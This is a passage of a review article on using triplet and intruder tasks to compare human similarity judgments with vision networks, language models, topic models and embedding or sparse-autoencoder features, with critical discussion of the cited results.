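The researchers next tested whether the training improved one-shot image classification, in which a simple classifier uses the network's representations to learn each category from a single labeled image. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets. DINOv2's accuracy increased 2.7-fold on a dataset of pet breeds.

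The BREEDS benchmarks test whether a classifier can recognize examples that differ systematically from its training examples. It might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds. Every student model improved on all four benchmarks. Each also improved on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

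The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. SigLIP got slightly worse at recognizing corrupted photographs and artistic depictions of objects. SigLIP 2, a stronger network that the researchers tested separately, gained little or got worse on variations of ImageNet, though it usually improved on one-shot classification and BREEDS.

The kind of similarity that people judge also seems to matter. In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on judgments of perceptual similarity, which can depend on layout and camera position. This improved counting, depth estimation and image retrieval but made the networks worse at classifying natural images. Judgments about layout may be less useful for naming objects than judgments about what the objects are.

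In an outside test of nine AligNet models, Mahner and colleagues found that average accuracy on human triplet choices rose from 48.0 to 57.9 percent. The models' predictions of activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects, also improved, with the average correlation rising from 0.352 to 0.404. The brain result is stronger evidence of a general change because AligNet's training did not use brain data.

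### How much of the gain comes from people

To separate the effect of the human judgments from that of the rest of the method, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP as the teacher, without W and b. They also tried adjusting each student's representations linearly to THINGS, without any further training. Averaging the seven students' scores on Levels gives:

| Kind of triplet | Original | Linear adjustment only | Teacher without human judgments | Full AligNet |
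|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 44.5% | 55.4% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Within a category | 51.6% | 50.4% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Category boundary | 86.7% | 90.0% | 91.4% | 93.8% |

On broad categories, the unadjusted teacher provides about 10 of the 23 points gained, and adding human judgments provides the other 13. Within categories, the unadjusted teacher provides about two thirds of the gain. The larger share from human judgments on broad categories fits the THINGS data, where most triplets contain different kinds of object.

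The averages don't show how much the students differed. For SigLIP, linear adjustment alone gave 68.17 percent on broad categories, almost the same as AligNet's 68.47. For CapPa, it was slightly better than AligNet. These two networks seem to have already contained the necessary information. ViT-B, which had learned only from ImageNet labels, rose from 36.10 to just 40.96 percent with linear adjustment but reached 67.72 percent with AligNet.

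The human judgments contributed less to one-shot classification. The human-adjusted teacher led to higher accuracy than the unadjusted one in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, but the differences were much smaller than the overall improvement from training. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the improvement "in large part" to the teacher and the training method. Even the unadjusted teacher had some human influence, since it had learned from images paired with text.

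Students trained on random triplets did consistently and substantially worse at one-shot classification than those trained on triplets from clusters. Grouping the images by ImageNet's category labels instead of by cluster made almost no difference. Training seems to work better when each triplet contains two related images and one unrelated one, whether the grouping comes from a human-adjusted network or from ordinary labels.

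In tests with DINOv1 and SigLIP, training directly on the THINGS answers nearly always reduced one-shot ImageNet accuracy below the original network's, and even accuracy on THINGS stayed below AligNet's. The students probably overfitted the small set of 1,854 photographs. However, the comparison also changed how the triplets were sampled and replaced probabilities with single answers, so it can't show which difference mattered most.

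A separate experiment examined what the human judgments changed. The researchers trained ViT-B with each teacher and selected 200 pairs of images from the same category on which the two versions disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the images in each pair were in content, ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings correlated at 0.641 with similarity in the version trained with human judgments and at −0.122 with similarity in the version trained without them. The version without human judgments often placed images far apart when they differed in style, such as a color and a black-and-white photograph of a red panda. But the instruction to ignore such differences favored the version with human judgments, and the pairs were extreme cases.

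Networks may also learn much of this structure without human similarity judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports on networks trained to sort images into very broad categories. Although these networks had not learned from similarity judgments, they matched the THINGS similarities better than any other network in the comparison, which included ordinary classifiers, DINO and CLIP. AligNet training likewise tends to bring images from the same broad category, such as animals, closer together and to move images from different broad categories farther apart.

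### Training language models to explain their choices

Multimodal language models accept both images and text and answer in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, matched the majority on 61.3 percent of broad-category triplets in Levels. This was better than any of the seven students before AligNet training but worse than all of them after it. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (October 2026), E, Du and colleagues tried to improve such models by training them to give reasons with their answers.

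The researchers took 80,000 human judgments from THINGS and the 66 dimensions that SPoSE had found. For each triplet, they used the removal test that Mahner and colleagues had applied to VGG-16 to find the dimension that most affected the human choice. Another language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL to produce these explanations followed by the human answers, mixing in about 229,000 examples of other tasks to preserve general abilities.

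The table shows accuracy on 453,642 new triplets, for which the noise ceiling is 68.74 percent:

| Model size | Immediate answer | Reasoning before answering | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.48% | 53.37% | 56.81% |
| 8 billion parameters | 40.46% | 52.28% | 56.99% |
| 30 billion parameters | 37.09% | 55.38% | 56.21% |

Asking the untrained models to reason before answering helped much more than training did, and the largest model gained less than one point from training. The trained models also remained below the roughly 61 percent that the best vision networks reach with linear probing. Their test was easier than the networks' test in one respect, because although the triplets were new, each of the 1,854 objects had appeared in about 130 of the 80,000 training triplets on average.

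Training on explanations worked better than training on answers alone. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 56.63 percent before training, 56.21 percent after training on answers and 59.29 percent with explanations. For the smallest Qwen3-VL, generic explanations that didn't use the dimensions lowered accuracy to 47.57 percent. E and colleagues conclude that the dimensions provide the benefit, but they tested answer-only training on one model and generic explanations on the other.

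The explanations were often poor. In a triplet of a corset, bacon and a piggy bank, people picked the corset as the odd one out, and the most influential dimension was food. The generated explanation linked the piggy bank to food by saying that its savings could buy some. Another language model, Kimi-K3, checked a sample and judged 73 percent of explanations factually correct, 70 percent logically valid and only 55 percent free of forced connections. A trained model may therefore learn to give a plausible justification for the human answer, even if nobody chose the answer for that reason.

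On general tests, all three model sizes improved by 3 to 4 points on MMMU, which has college-level questions with images, but declined on MMBench, a broader test of image understanding. The largest model's MMBench score fell from 87.44 to 83.86 percent. The extra examples of other tasks could also have caused some of these changes. Training a model only on those examples would show how much they contributed.

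## Giving the triplet task to language models

A language model can take the triplet task much as a person does, by reading the question and replying in words. Researchers collect thousands of replies and compute a similarity space from them, using the same kinds of algorithm they use for human replies. The resulting spaces and their dimensions partly match human ones. But a model's answers also depend on the wording of the question, the order of the items, and how well the model follows instructions. A poor match therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model represents things differently from people.

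### Asking a model instead of reading its representations

To get a choice from a vision network, a researcher has to pick a layer and a similarity measure, and both affect the result. Asking a language model for its choice directly avoids these decisions. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) argue that no general method exists for finding which parts of a language model carry its knowledge of meaning, so giving people and models the same test is fairer. Asking also works for commercial models whose representations are not public.

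Similarities based on a model's answers can differ from those based on its representations. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 48 objects. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55, and answers and representations matched human similarities about equally well (0.51 and 0.49). For Qwen2-VL, which also accepts images, the two sets correlated at only 0.38, and the answers matched human similarities much better than the representations did (0.70 against 0.42). The Qwen2-VL comparison is uneven because the representations came only from the part of the model that processes images, while the answers drew on the whole model.

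A model asked to judge a triplet has to understand the question, compare the items and name one of them, and a failure at any step looks like a disagreement about similarity. In the study by E and colleagues, the largest Qwen3-VL model matched people's choices much more often when it reasoned before answering, although its knowledge of the objects was the same.

Sampling also affects the answers. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a less probable word. Studdiford and colleagues used each model's default settings, so some models may have given noisier answers than others for reasons unrelated to how they judge similarity.

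### Item order

McKnight and Fyshe (2024), in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, gave GPT-3.5 the names of the objects in 1.46 million THINGS triplets and asked for the one that didn't match. The model strongly favored some positions in the list over others, while people had chosen each position about equally often. The researchers therefore asked about each triplet in all six possible orders and took the most common answer, breaking ties at random. (They report about 4.4 million responses, although six per triplet would make 8.8 million.)

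Suppose a model gives each object a score for how odd it seems, 1.0 for a tractor, 0.6 for a parrot and 0.1 for a chick, and adds a bonus to whichever object comes first. Each object comes first in two of the six orders:

| First object listed | Answer with a bonus of 0.5 | Answer with a bonus of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor | Tractor | Tractor |
| Parrot | Parrot | Parrot |
| Chick | Tractor | Chick |

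With the smaller bonus, a single random order gives the wrong answer a third of the time, but the tractor wins the vote across all six orders by four to two. With the larger bonus, each object gets two votes and the result is random. Asking in every order therefore corrects a moderate preference, but if the preference is strong, it only replaces biased answers with random ones. An anchored question has just two orders if the reference stays in place, so asking in every order takes a third as many queries.

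Even after the vote, similarities from GPT-3.5's answers correlated at only 0.44 with those from people's answers, compared with 0.93 for a separate set of human answers. GPT-3.5 read names while people saw photographs, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since people's judgments of nouns gave similarities close to those from photographs.

GPT-3.5's answers cost only $722, but McKnight and Fyshe found that using them to fill gaps in human data made the data worse. Similarities computed from one eighth of the human judgments alone correlated at 0.85 with those from a separate set of human judgments. When the researchers filled in the other seven eighths with GPT-3.5's answers, the correlation fell to 0.51.

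### One model, three tasks

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, asked whether a model's similarities stay the same when the task changes. They used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, and measured human similarity in three ways:

- Belgian students had listed features of each item in Dutch for an earlier study, and four raters had then checked which features applied to which items.
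- Eighteen American online workers each answered 200 anchored triplet questions in English.
- Ten other workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

The researchers compared the maps using a squared Procrustes correlation. This procedure shifts, rotates and rescales one map to fit another as closely as possible, then measures how much of the variation in one map the other accounts for. The squared correlation between the human maps was 0.96 for features and triplets, 0.84 for features and ratings, and 0.72 for triplets and ratings. The feature and triplet maps matched closely even though the two groups differed in language and country as well as task.

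GPT-3 then did all three tasks. Its maps matched the human ones as follows:

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing and checking features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Rating pairs | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's feature map and triplet map matched at 0.72, the same as the lowest human figure. Its ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either map. Suresh and colleagues concluded that language models may lack the stable conceptual "core" that is thought to guide people's behavior across tasks.

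The results support a narrower conclusion, because most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from the ratings. Ten people rated each pair, while GPT-3 apparently gave a single whole number, so its scores are much coarser. The instructions also differed between people and models. The paper concludes that GPT-3's triplets match human features poorly, but the 0.82 in its results is a fairly good match.

High scores are also easy to get with these items because the main pattern on the human maps is the split between tools and animals. If this split made up 95 percent of the variation on each of two maps, and the rest was unrelated, the maps would still match at about 0.90. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-3 and people agree on which reptiles are most alike. Suresh and colleagues looked at how the items clustered and found that GPT-3's triplets arranged the items within each category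 very differently from people's.

The two FLAN models, smaller open models from Google, sometimes failed in more basic ways. Both judged an alligator to be more similar to a shovel than a spanner was. Asked whether a shovel is more like a caiman or a crocodile, one of them answered "dangerous." The other gave ratings that did not separate the animals from the tools. Such failures may reflect the models' ability to do the task more than their concepts. Having models reason step by step brought some of them closer to people. It also made some, but not all, more consistent across tasks, though none became as consistent as people.

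### Dimensions from 4.7 million model judgments

Du and colleagues gave the 4.7 million triplets that people had judged in THINGS to two now outdated models. GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short definition, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers then used SPoSE to find dimensions in each model's answers, as others had done with people's answers.

They kept 66 dimensions for each model because the human data had produced 66, so the equal numbers are not a finding. McKnight and Fyshe, working with fewer triplets, described GPT-3.5's answers with 39. The results that could have come out differently are in the table:

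| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers from the same source predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
| Objects assigned to the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

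The dimensions captured about 74 percent of the possible improvement over guessing for each model, compared with 91 percent for people. The models' ceilings are surprisingly low, given that Du and colleagues estimated them by repeating questions at a temperature of 0.01, where a model should give nearly the same answer every time. They report using the same prompt for each repeat, but if the order of the objects changed between repeats, a position preference like the one McKnight and Fyshe found could explain the low ceilings.

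A model dimension counted as matching a human one if the two correlated above 0.4. With 1,854 objects, such a correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance, but at 0.4 two dimensions share only 16 percent of their variation. The matches included dimensions for animals, food and electronics. The models also split some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for livestock and wild animals, or for frozen treats and hot drinks.

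Neither model had dimensions for specific colors such as red or black. In one triplet, the human choice depended mainly on redness, while GPT-3.5's depended on whether objects were protective. The missing colors fit the finding in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) that models trained without sensory experience don't recover the sensory and motor features of human concepts. But Stoinski and colleagues found no color dimensions in people's judgments of object nouns either, so GPT-3.5 may lack them only because it was given words. That doesn't explain their absence in Gemini, which saw the photographs.

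Du and colleagues compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. The models had never judged these scenes, so the researchers used CLIP to predict each scene's coordinates on the dimensions. They then tested how well similarities between scenes on the dimensions matched similarities between patterns of brain activity. GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60 percent as well as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85 percent. When the researchers instead used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, the figures were 90 percent for GPT-3.5 and nearly 100 percent for Gemini.

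These results partly reflect CLIP, which supplied the coordinates in every case. But CLIP can't fully explain them, because dimensions the researchers derived from CLIP itself matched the brain less well than Gemini's did, especially in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) cite the study as evidence that independently trained systems organize meaning in similar ways. They also warn that such similarities could come from the algorithms that produce the representations, or from the fact that all the data comes from people. Both concerns apply here, because SPoSE looks for sparse, nonnegative dimensions in any set of answers and both models learned from text that people wrote. However, Du and colleagues found that SPoSE gives uninterpretable dimensions when the choices come from random representations, so the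 algorithm alone doesn't create the meaningful ones. Their results still can't show whether the models formed their own concepts of objects or learned how people describe them.

### What predicts a match across 77 models

Studdiford and colleagues tested which properties of a language model predict a good match with people. They asked 77 open models, with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters, 35,000 anchored questions each about 128 THINGS objects. From each model's answers they computed a map with 30 dimensions, and compared it with a map based on the human SPoSE dimensions. The score was

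R² = 1 − (squared mismatch after fitting) / (squared spread of the human map),

where the fitting shifts, rotates and rescales the model's map.

The best model scored 0.49 and the worst 0.03. Even a meaningless map can score above zero, because rotating it for the best fit produces some match by chance. Two unrelated maps of 128 points spread evenly over 30 dimensions would score about 0.17. The score would be lower if the points varied mainly along a few dimensions, but scores around 0.1 may still reflect no real agreement.

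Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Five pairs of models show the usual effect and an exception:

| Model | Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.363 | 0.492 |
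| Falcon | 7 billion | 0.175 | 0.103 |

The small Gemma 3 model with instruction tuning scored three times as high as the large one without it. Across all models, parameter count correlated with the score at 0.45, but it was not a reliable predictor in a regression that included the models' other properties. Instruction tuning raised the predicted score by 0.13 in that regression. Models with wider layers and those with longer context windows also scored higher. Size may still matter indirectly, because larger models usually have wider layers. The effects of instruction tuning, layer width and context length also appeared in a second set of 213 emotion words.

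Studdiford and colleagues interpret the effect of instruction tuning as a change in the models' representations. Tuning may instead mainly teach models to answer the question. An untuned model continues text rather than responding to requests, and if many of its replies are arbitrary or depend on word order, its map will be noisy however well it represents the objects. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, had a correlation of 0.68 with how well models matched people, almost as high as the 0.71 for scores on a broad knowledge test. Comparing a model's internal representations before and after tuning would help separate the two explanations.

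The human and model data also came from different tasks. People picked the odd one out of three photographs, while the models read an object's name and chose which of two others was more like it. To check the method, Studdiford and colleagues took human judgments of 77 concepts from this second, anchored kind of task and analyzed them with both SPoSE and the crowd kernel algorithm they had used for the models. The two resulting maps matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99.

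This check shows that the algorithms are interchangeable, but it used only anchored answers, so it doesn't show that the two forms of question are interchangeable too. In the visualization study by Demiralp and colleagues, the two forms produced different clusters from the same shapes and colors. Giving both forms to the same people, or asking some of the models for the odd one out, would directly test whether the form matters here. All 77 models had the same mismatch with the human data, so the mismatch is more likely to have lowered scores in general than to have changed which properties predict a high score.

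### Whether the inconsistency persists

A revised version of the study added GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some of the open models did, even though it scored much higher on a difficult reasoning benchmark. Higher scores on such benchmarks therefore don't guarantee a closer match with people on triplets. GPT-5.4 did only the triplet task, so the result doesn't show whether its similarities would change with the task, as GPT-3's did.

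There is some evidence that language models have a stable conceptual core. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 definitions of objects and examined its internal representations as it identified the word each definition described. Before each definition, the model saw a varying number of example definitions paired with the right words. The similarities between objects after a single example correlated at 0.80 with those after 120 examples. With 24 or more, the correlation reached 0.97. The relations between concepts therefore stayed much the same whichever examples the model had seen.

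These representations also predicted 52.4 percent of human odd-one-out choices in THINGS, compared with 43.5 percent for fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. A model can have stable internal similarities and still give inconsistent answers if it converts those similarities badly into ratings. This study used examples to change the context but not the task, so it doesn't directly test the 2023 finding either.

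Whether current models are still inconsistent across tasks is an open question. Repeating the comparison would take only 3,600 triplets, 435 ratings and 17,400 yes-or-no questions about features. Asking for each rating several times would also show how much of GPT-3's inconsistency came from the coarse rating scale.

### Testing whether steering changes similarity

People can judge the same objects by different criteria when told to. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used triplets to test whether language models can too. The 46 objects, all roughly round, were 25 manufactured items, such as balls, and 21 fruits and vegetables. Size and kind were unrelated, so an orange could be close to a ball in size and to a pumpkin in kind. People judged which of two objects was more like a third, either in size or in kind.

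The researchers tried to steer three models, which means changing their behavior without retraining them. The simplest method was to name the criterion in the question or give examples. The other methods left the question neutral and changed the model's internal activity while it answered. Task vectors copy in the activity that examples of the task produce. The difference-in-means method adds the average difference in activity between examples that use the criterion and examples that don't. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activity into more interpretable features, let researchers strengthen a single feature.

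Triplets test two things here. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct by the objects' actual size or kind. The match with people compares a map of the model's answers with the human map for the same criterion. Naming the criterion gave much higher accuracy than changing internal activity did. Its effect on the match with people was mixed, as these Procrustes correlations show:

| Model | Kind, neutral question | Kind, criterion named | Size, neutral question | Size, criterion named |
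|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

With a neutral question, all three models judged similarity mostly by kind. Asking about size brought only the largest model closer to the human size map and moved Qwen2.5 further away.

A model can judge size accurately without matching people, because meaning may also influence people's judgments of size. Robinson and colleagues found this kind of influence when they asked people about appearance. If people asked about size place an orange slightly closer to a lemon than to a baseball, although the baseball is nearer in size, a model that compares only diameters will match their judgments less closely because it is more accurate.

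In several cases, changing a model's internal activity gave a worse match with human judgments than leaving the model unsteered. For the smaller Gemma model, the match with human judgments of kind was 0.71 with a neutral question and no steering, but between 0.52 and 0.59 with the three internal methods. Steering it toward size with a sparse autoencoder gave a match of 0.56, which Studdiford and colleagues count as significant. But the match was already 0.55 without steering, so the comparison gives no evidence that steering caused it.

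The researchers also gave the models each question in only one order, because people had seen only one. A preference for the first or second option could therefore have lowered some scores. Repeating each question with the two options swapped would show how often a model's answer depended on position rather than on size or kind.

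## Finding a planted intruder in topics and model features

Unlike an ordinary odd-one-out judgment, an intruder task has a correct answer, because the experimenter plants an item from elsewhere in a group that an algorithm has put together. If people can find the planted item, the others probably have something recognizable in common, so their accuracy measures the quality of the group. Most intruder tasks show five or six items instead of three, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly to 20 or 17 percent.

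### Intruders in topic models

A topic model is an algorithm for finding themes in a collection of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and each document is a mixture of topics. The topics are not specified in advance, so there is no list of correct ones to check the results against. Researchers used to compare models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words of documents it was not trained on. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, instead tested whether people could make sense of the topics. They cite no research on triads or other odd-one-out tasks, so their test's resemblance to the psychologists' method may be a coincidence.

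For each word intrusion trial, they took a topic's five most probable words and added one that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. The second condition keeps out rare words, which people might reject just for being unusual. In their example, the words are dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, and most people readily pick apple. The score is

model precision = people who chose the planted word / people who answered.

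If seven of eight people pick the intruder, apple, the topic's precision is 0.875. A topic from *New York Times* articles scored much lower. Its own words were committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and seven of eight people chose taxis as the word that didn't fit. Because taxis came from the model's topic and wasn't the word the experimenters had planted, the topic's precision was at most 0.125, despite the strong agreement.

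Topic intrusion tests whether a model assigns the right topics to a document. People saw an article's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three were the article's main topics according to the model, and the fourth was an improbable one. The score is

topic log odds = average of (log θ_planted − log θ_chosen),

where θ is the share of the article that the model assigns to a topic. Suppose the three main topics have shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, and the planted one has 0.01. Choosing the planted topic scores 0, choosing the topic with 0.15 scores −2.7, and choosing the one with 0.50 scores −3.9. The measure thus penalizes a mistake more when the model considers the chosen topic important. It also penalizes confident models. If the planted topic had a share of 0.0001, choosing the topic with 0.15 would score −7.3.

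### Better predictions, less interpretable topics

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight online workers did each set of trials. The correlated topic model (CTM), which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted unseen documents best, but its topics had the lowest scores on both human tasks. Across the models, precision tended to fall as likelihood rose.

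CTM's statistical lead was small and inconsistent. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave unseen words a probability about 4 percent higher on average than latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most widely used topic model, did. It had the highest likelihood in three of the six comparisons. When the researchers instead measured how highly each model ranked the words that actually appeared, CTM led in five.

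Chang and colleagues also point out that CTM may have faced harder trials. CTM is designed to find related topics, and an intruder from a closely related topic is difficult to spot. The results are good evidence that better predictions don't guarantee more understandable topics, but weaker evidence of a trade-off between the two.

### What makes an intruder easy to find

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, asked other workers to rate the same topics for coherence, with the intruders removed. Across whole models, the ratings and the intruder scores agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.92 for the news articles. For single topics, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.64. Some of the largest disagreements were:

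| Words in the trial | Coherence rating (0 to 1) | Intruder score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Census, ethnic, female, male, population, village | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist | 0.14 | 1.00 |

In the business topic, people tended to choose "loch" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. One stray word like this can greatly lower an intruder score but hardly affects a rating of the whole list. In the census topic, the intruder was "village", which happened to fit the theme. The last topic makes little sense, but everyone found its intruder because it was so different from the other words.

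Topics with perfect scores can therefore still differ greatly. In *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, Morstatter and Liu (2016) asked people to choose two intruders although there was only one. People's second choices should be spread evenly among the real topic words if those words belong together equally well, but should concentrate on one word if it fits badly. The entropy of these choices was almost unrelated to the ordinary intruder score, with a correlation of 0.09.

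Everyone picked out "shipping" as the intruder among Canada, Canadian, north, Ontario and http, but their second choices clustered strongly, presumably on http. For a topic about film and television, second choices were spread evenly, but the intruder was "bubblegrunge," which people could have picked without noticing what the other words had in common.

### Automatic scores and the dispute over them

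Lau and colleagues also automated the task. Their program counted how often each word occurred near the others in a large text collection, then used these counts to pick the intruder. It needed no human answers for training because the researchers already knew which words they had planted. When the counts came from the same kind of text as the topics, the correlation between the program's scores and human scores for whole models was mostly above 0.9, though this figure is imprecise because there were only nine models per collection. For single topics, the correlation was between 0.55 and 0.65, compared with about 0.75 between two groups of people.

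Most later researchers used a simpler coherence score that doesn't involve intruders, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For words a and b,

NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b),

where P(a) is the probability that a short stretch of text contains a, and P(a, b) that it contains both words. If each word appears in one stretch in 1,000 and both appear together in one in 10,000, they occur together 100 times as often as chance predicts, and NPMI is log 100 / log 10,000 = 0.5. Words that occur together only as often as chance predicts score 0, and words that always occur together score 1.

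The evidence that NPMI matched human judgments came from older models such as LDA. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers on newer topic models based on neural networks. All claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had systematically checked this with people. The study then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 workers per topic. One of the neural models, D-VAE, clearly scored highest on NPMI. People were better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics than in LDA's, but they rated LDA's topics as more coherent.

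Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as rival models to estimate how often NPMI is misleading. When the sets' NPMI scores differed by a statistically significant amount, their human intruder scores did not differ meaningfully in 33 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the texts used.

D-VAE's topics often contained specialized words. Workers said they knew the words in about 70 percent of its trials, compared with over 90 percent for the other models, and its human scores rose when the researchers excluded answers from people who didn't know the words. Workers can also fail to recognize a topic made of familiar words. Only 23 percent found the intruder in a topic with words such as bedroom, taxes and broker, which makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings. A low score may therefore reflect what the judges know.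 The follow-up paper *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) argues for evaluating topic models by how well they serve the people who use them to analyze documents.

The mismatch between automatic scores and intruder scores also appears with better-informed judges. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026), five philosophy students judged 330 trials, each with four words from a topic found in philosophy-of-science journals and one intruder. The students agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence but the lowest intruder accuracy, at 69 percent, while BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, at 90 percent.

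Prouteau and colleagues checked whether some models had received easier intruders. Accuracy was lower when the intruder was more similar to the topic words, but the correlation was only −0.15, and correcting for it didn't change the models' ranking. They also asked five other students to tell single topics from mixtures of two, using each model's most similar topics. Agreement fell to a kappa of 0.27, and Top2Vec did best. Its topics seem relatively distinct from one another, even though their words are not always recognizable as a group.

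Language models offer another way to automate the test. *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (Rahimi, Naacke and colleagues, 2023) reports that language-model scores based on the human tasks worked better than the older coherence scores and didn't reward meaningless topics. Language models can also produce the topics themselves. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), annotators saw five conversation summaries from one such topic and one from another, and found the intruder 93 to 98 percent of the time. These percentages are hard to compare with the earlier scores because a conversation summary gives a judge much more information than a single word.

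### Dimensions of word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and usually nobody knows what any one number means. The intruder test checks whether a dimension of the embedding is interpretable. Researchers take the words with the highest values on that dimension and add an intruder, a word that is low on it but high on another. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes this as the "de facto" evaluation of interpretability.

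*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) used the intruder test to compare ordinary embeddings with sparse ones, in which most values are zero. In one trial, the words were naval, industrial, technological, marine and the intruder, identity. Three judges found the intruder in 57 percent of trials for ordinary embeddings and 71 percent for sparse ones. Guessing would find it in 20 percent. *SPINE* (2017) describes a larger test of the same kind, with online workers and 300 of an embedding's 1,000 dimensions.

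*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that the test gives only a yes-or-no result for each dimension. Running several trials per dimension with different words would give a more graded score, but it takes many more judgments, which makes automation attractive. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) replaces the human judge with a ratio, the average distance from the top words to the intruder divided by the average distance among the top words. A high ratio shows that the top words form a tight group, but not that a person would recognize what they have in common.

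In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) used language models as judges instead. They tested both ends of 512 dimensions before and after independent component analysis (ICA), a transformation that looks for directions where a few words stand out from the rest. Three people found 31 percent of intruders before the transformation and 42 percent after it. The 42 percent is better than it looks, because most of the new dimensions seem to have a meaning at only one end. Someone who found every intruder at those ends and guessed at the others would score about 60 percent.

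GPT-3.5 favored words in certain positions, so the researchers gave it each trial five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and required at least three correct answers. It passed 28 percent of trials before the transformation and 46 percent after it. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the human ones, because independent random guesses would pass only about 6 percent of trials under this rule, while a person guessing once would be right 20 percent of the time. The two embeddings can still be compared fairly with each other, and both people and GPT-3.5 found the intruder more often in the transformed one.

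### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activity should respond to one kind of input. Researchers usually check a feature by having a language model describe it, then testing how well the description predicts when the feature is active. A low score may mean the feature has no clear meaning, or only that the description was bad. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid the need for a description by adapting the word intrusion test of Chang and colleagues.

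Each trial has five short texts. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, with the words that activate it highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has random words highlighted so that it doesn't stand out. The two researchers judged the trials themselves, for 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent when the texts activated the feature most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

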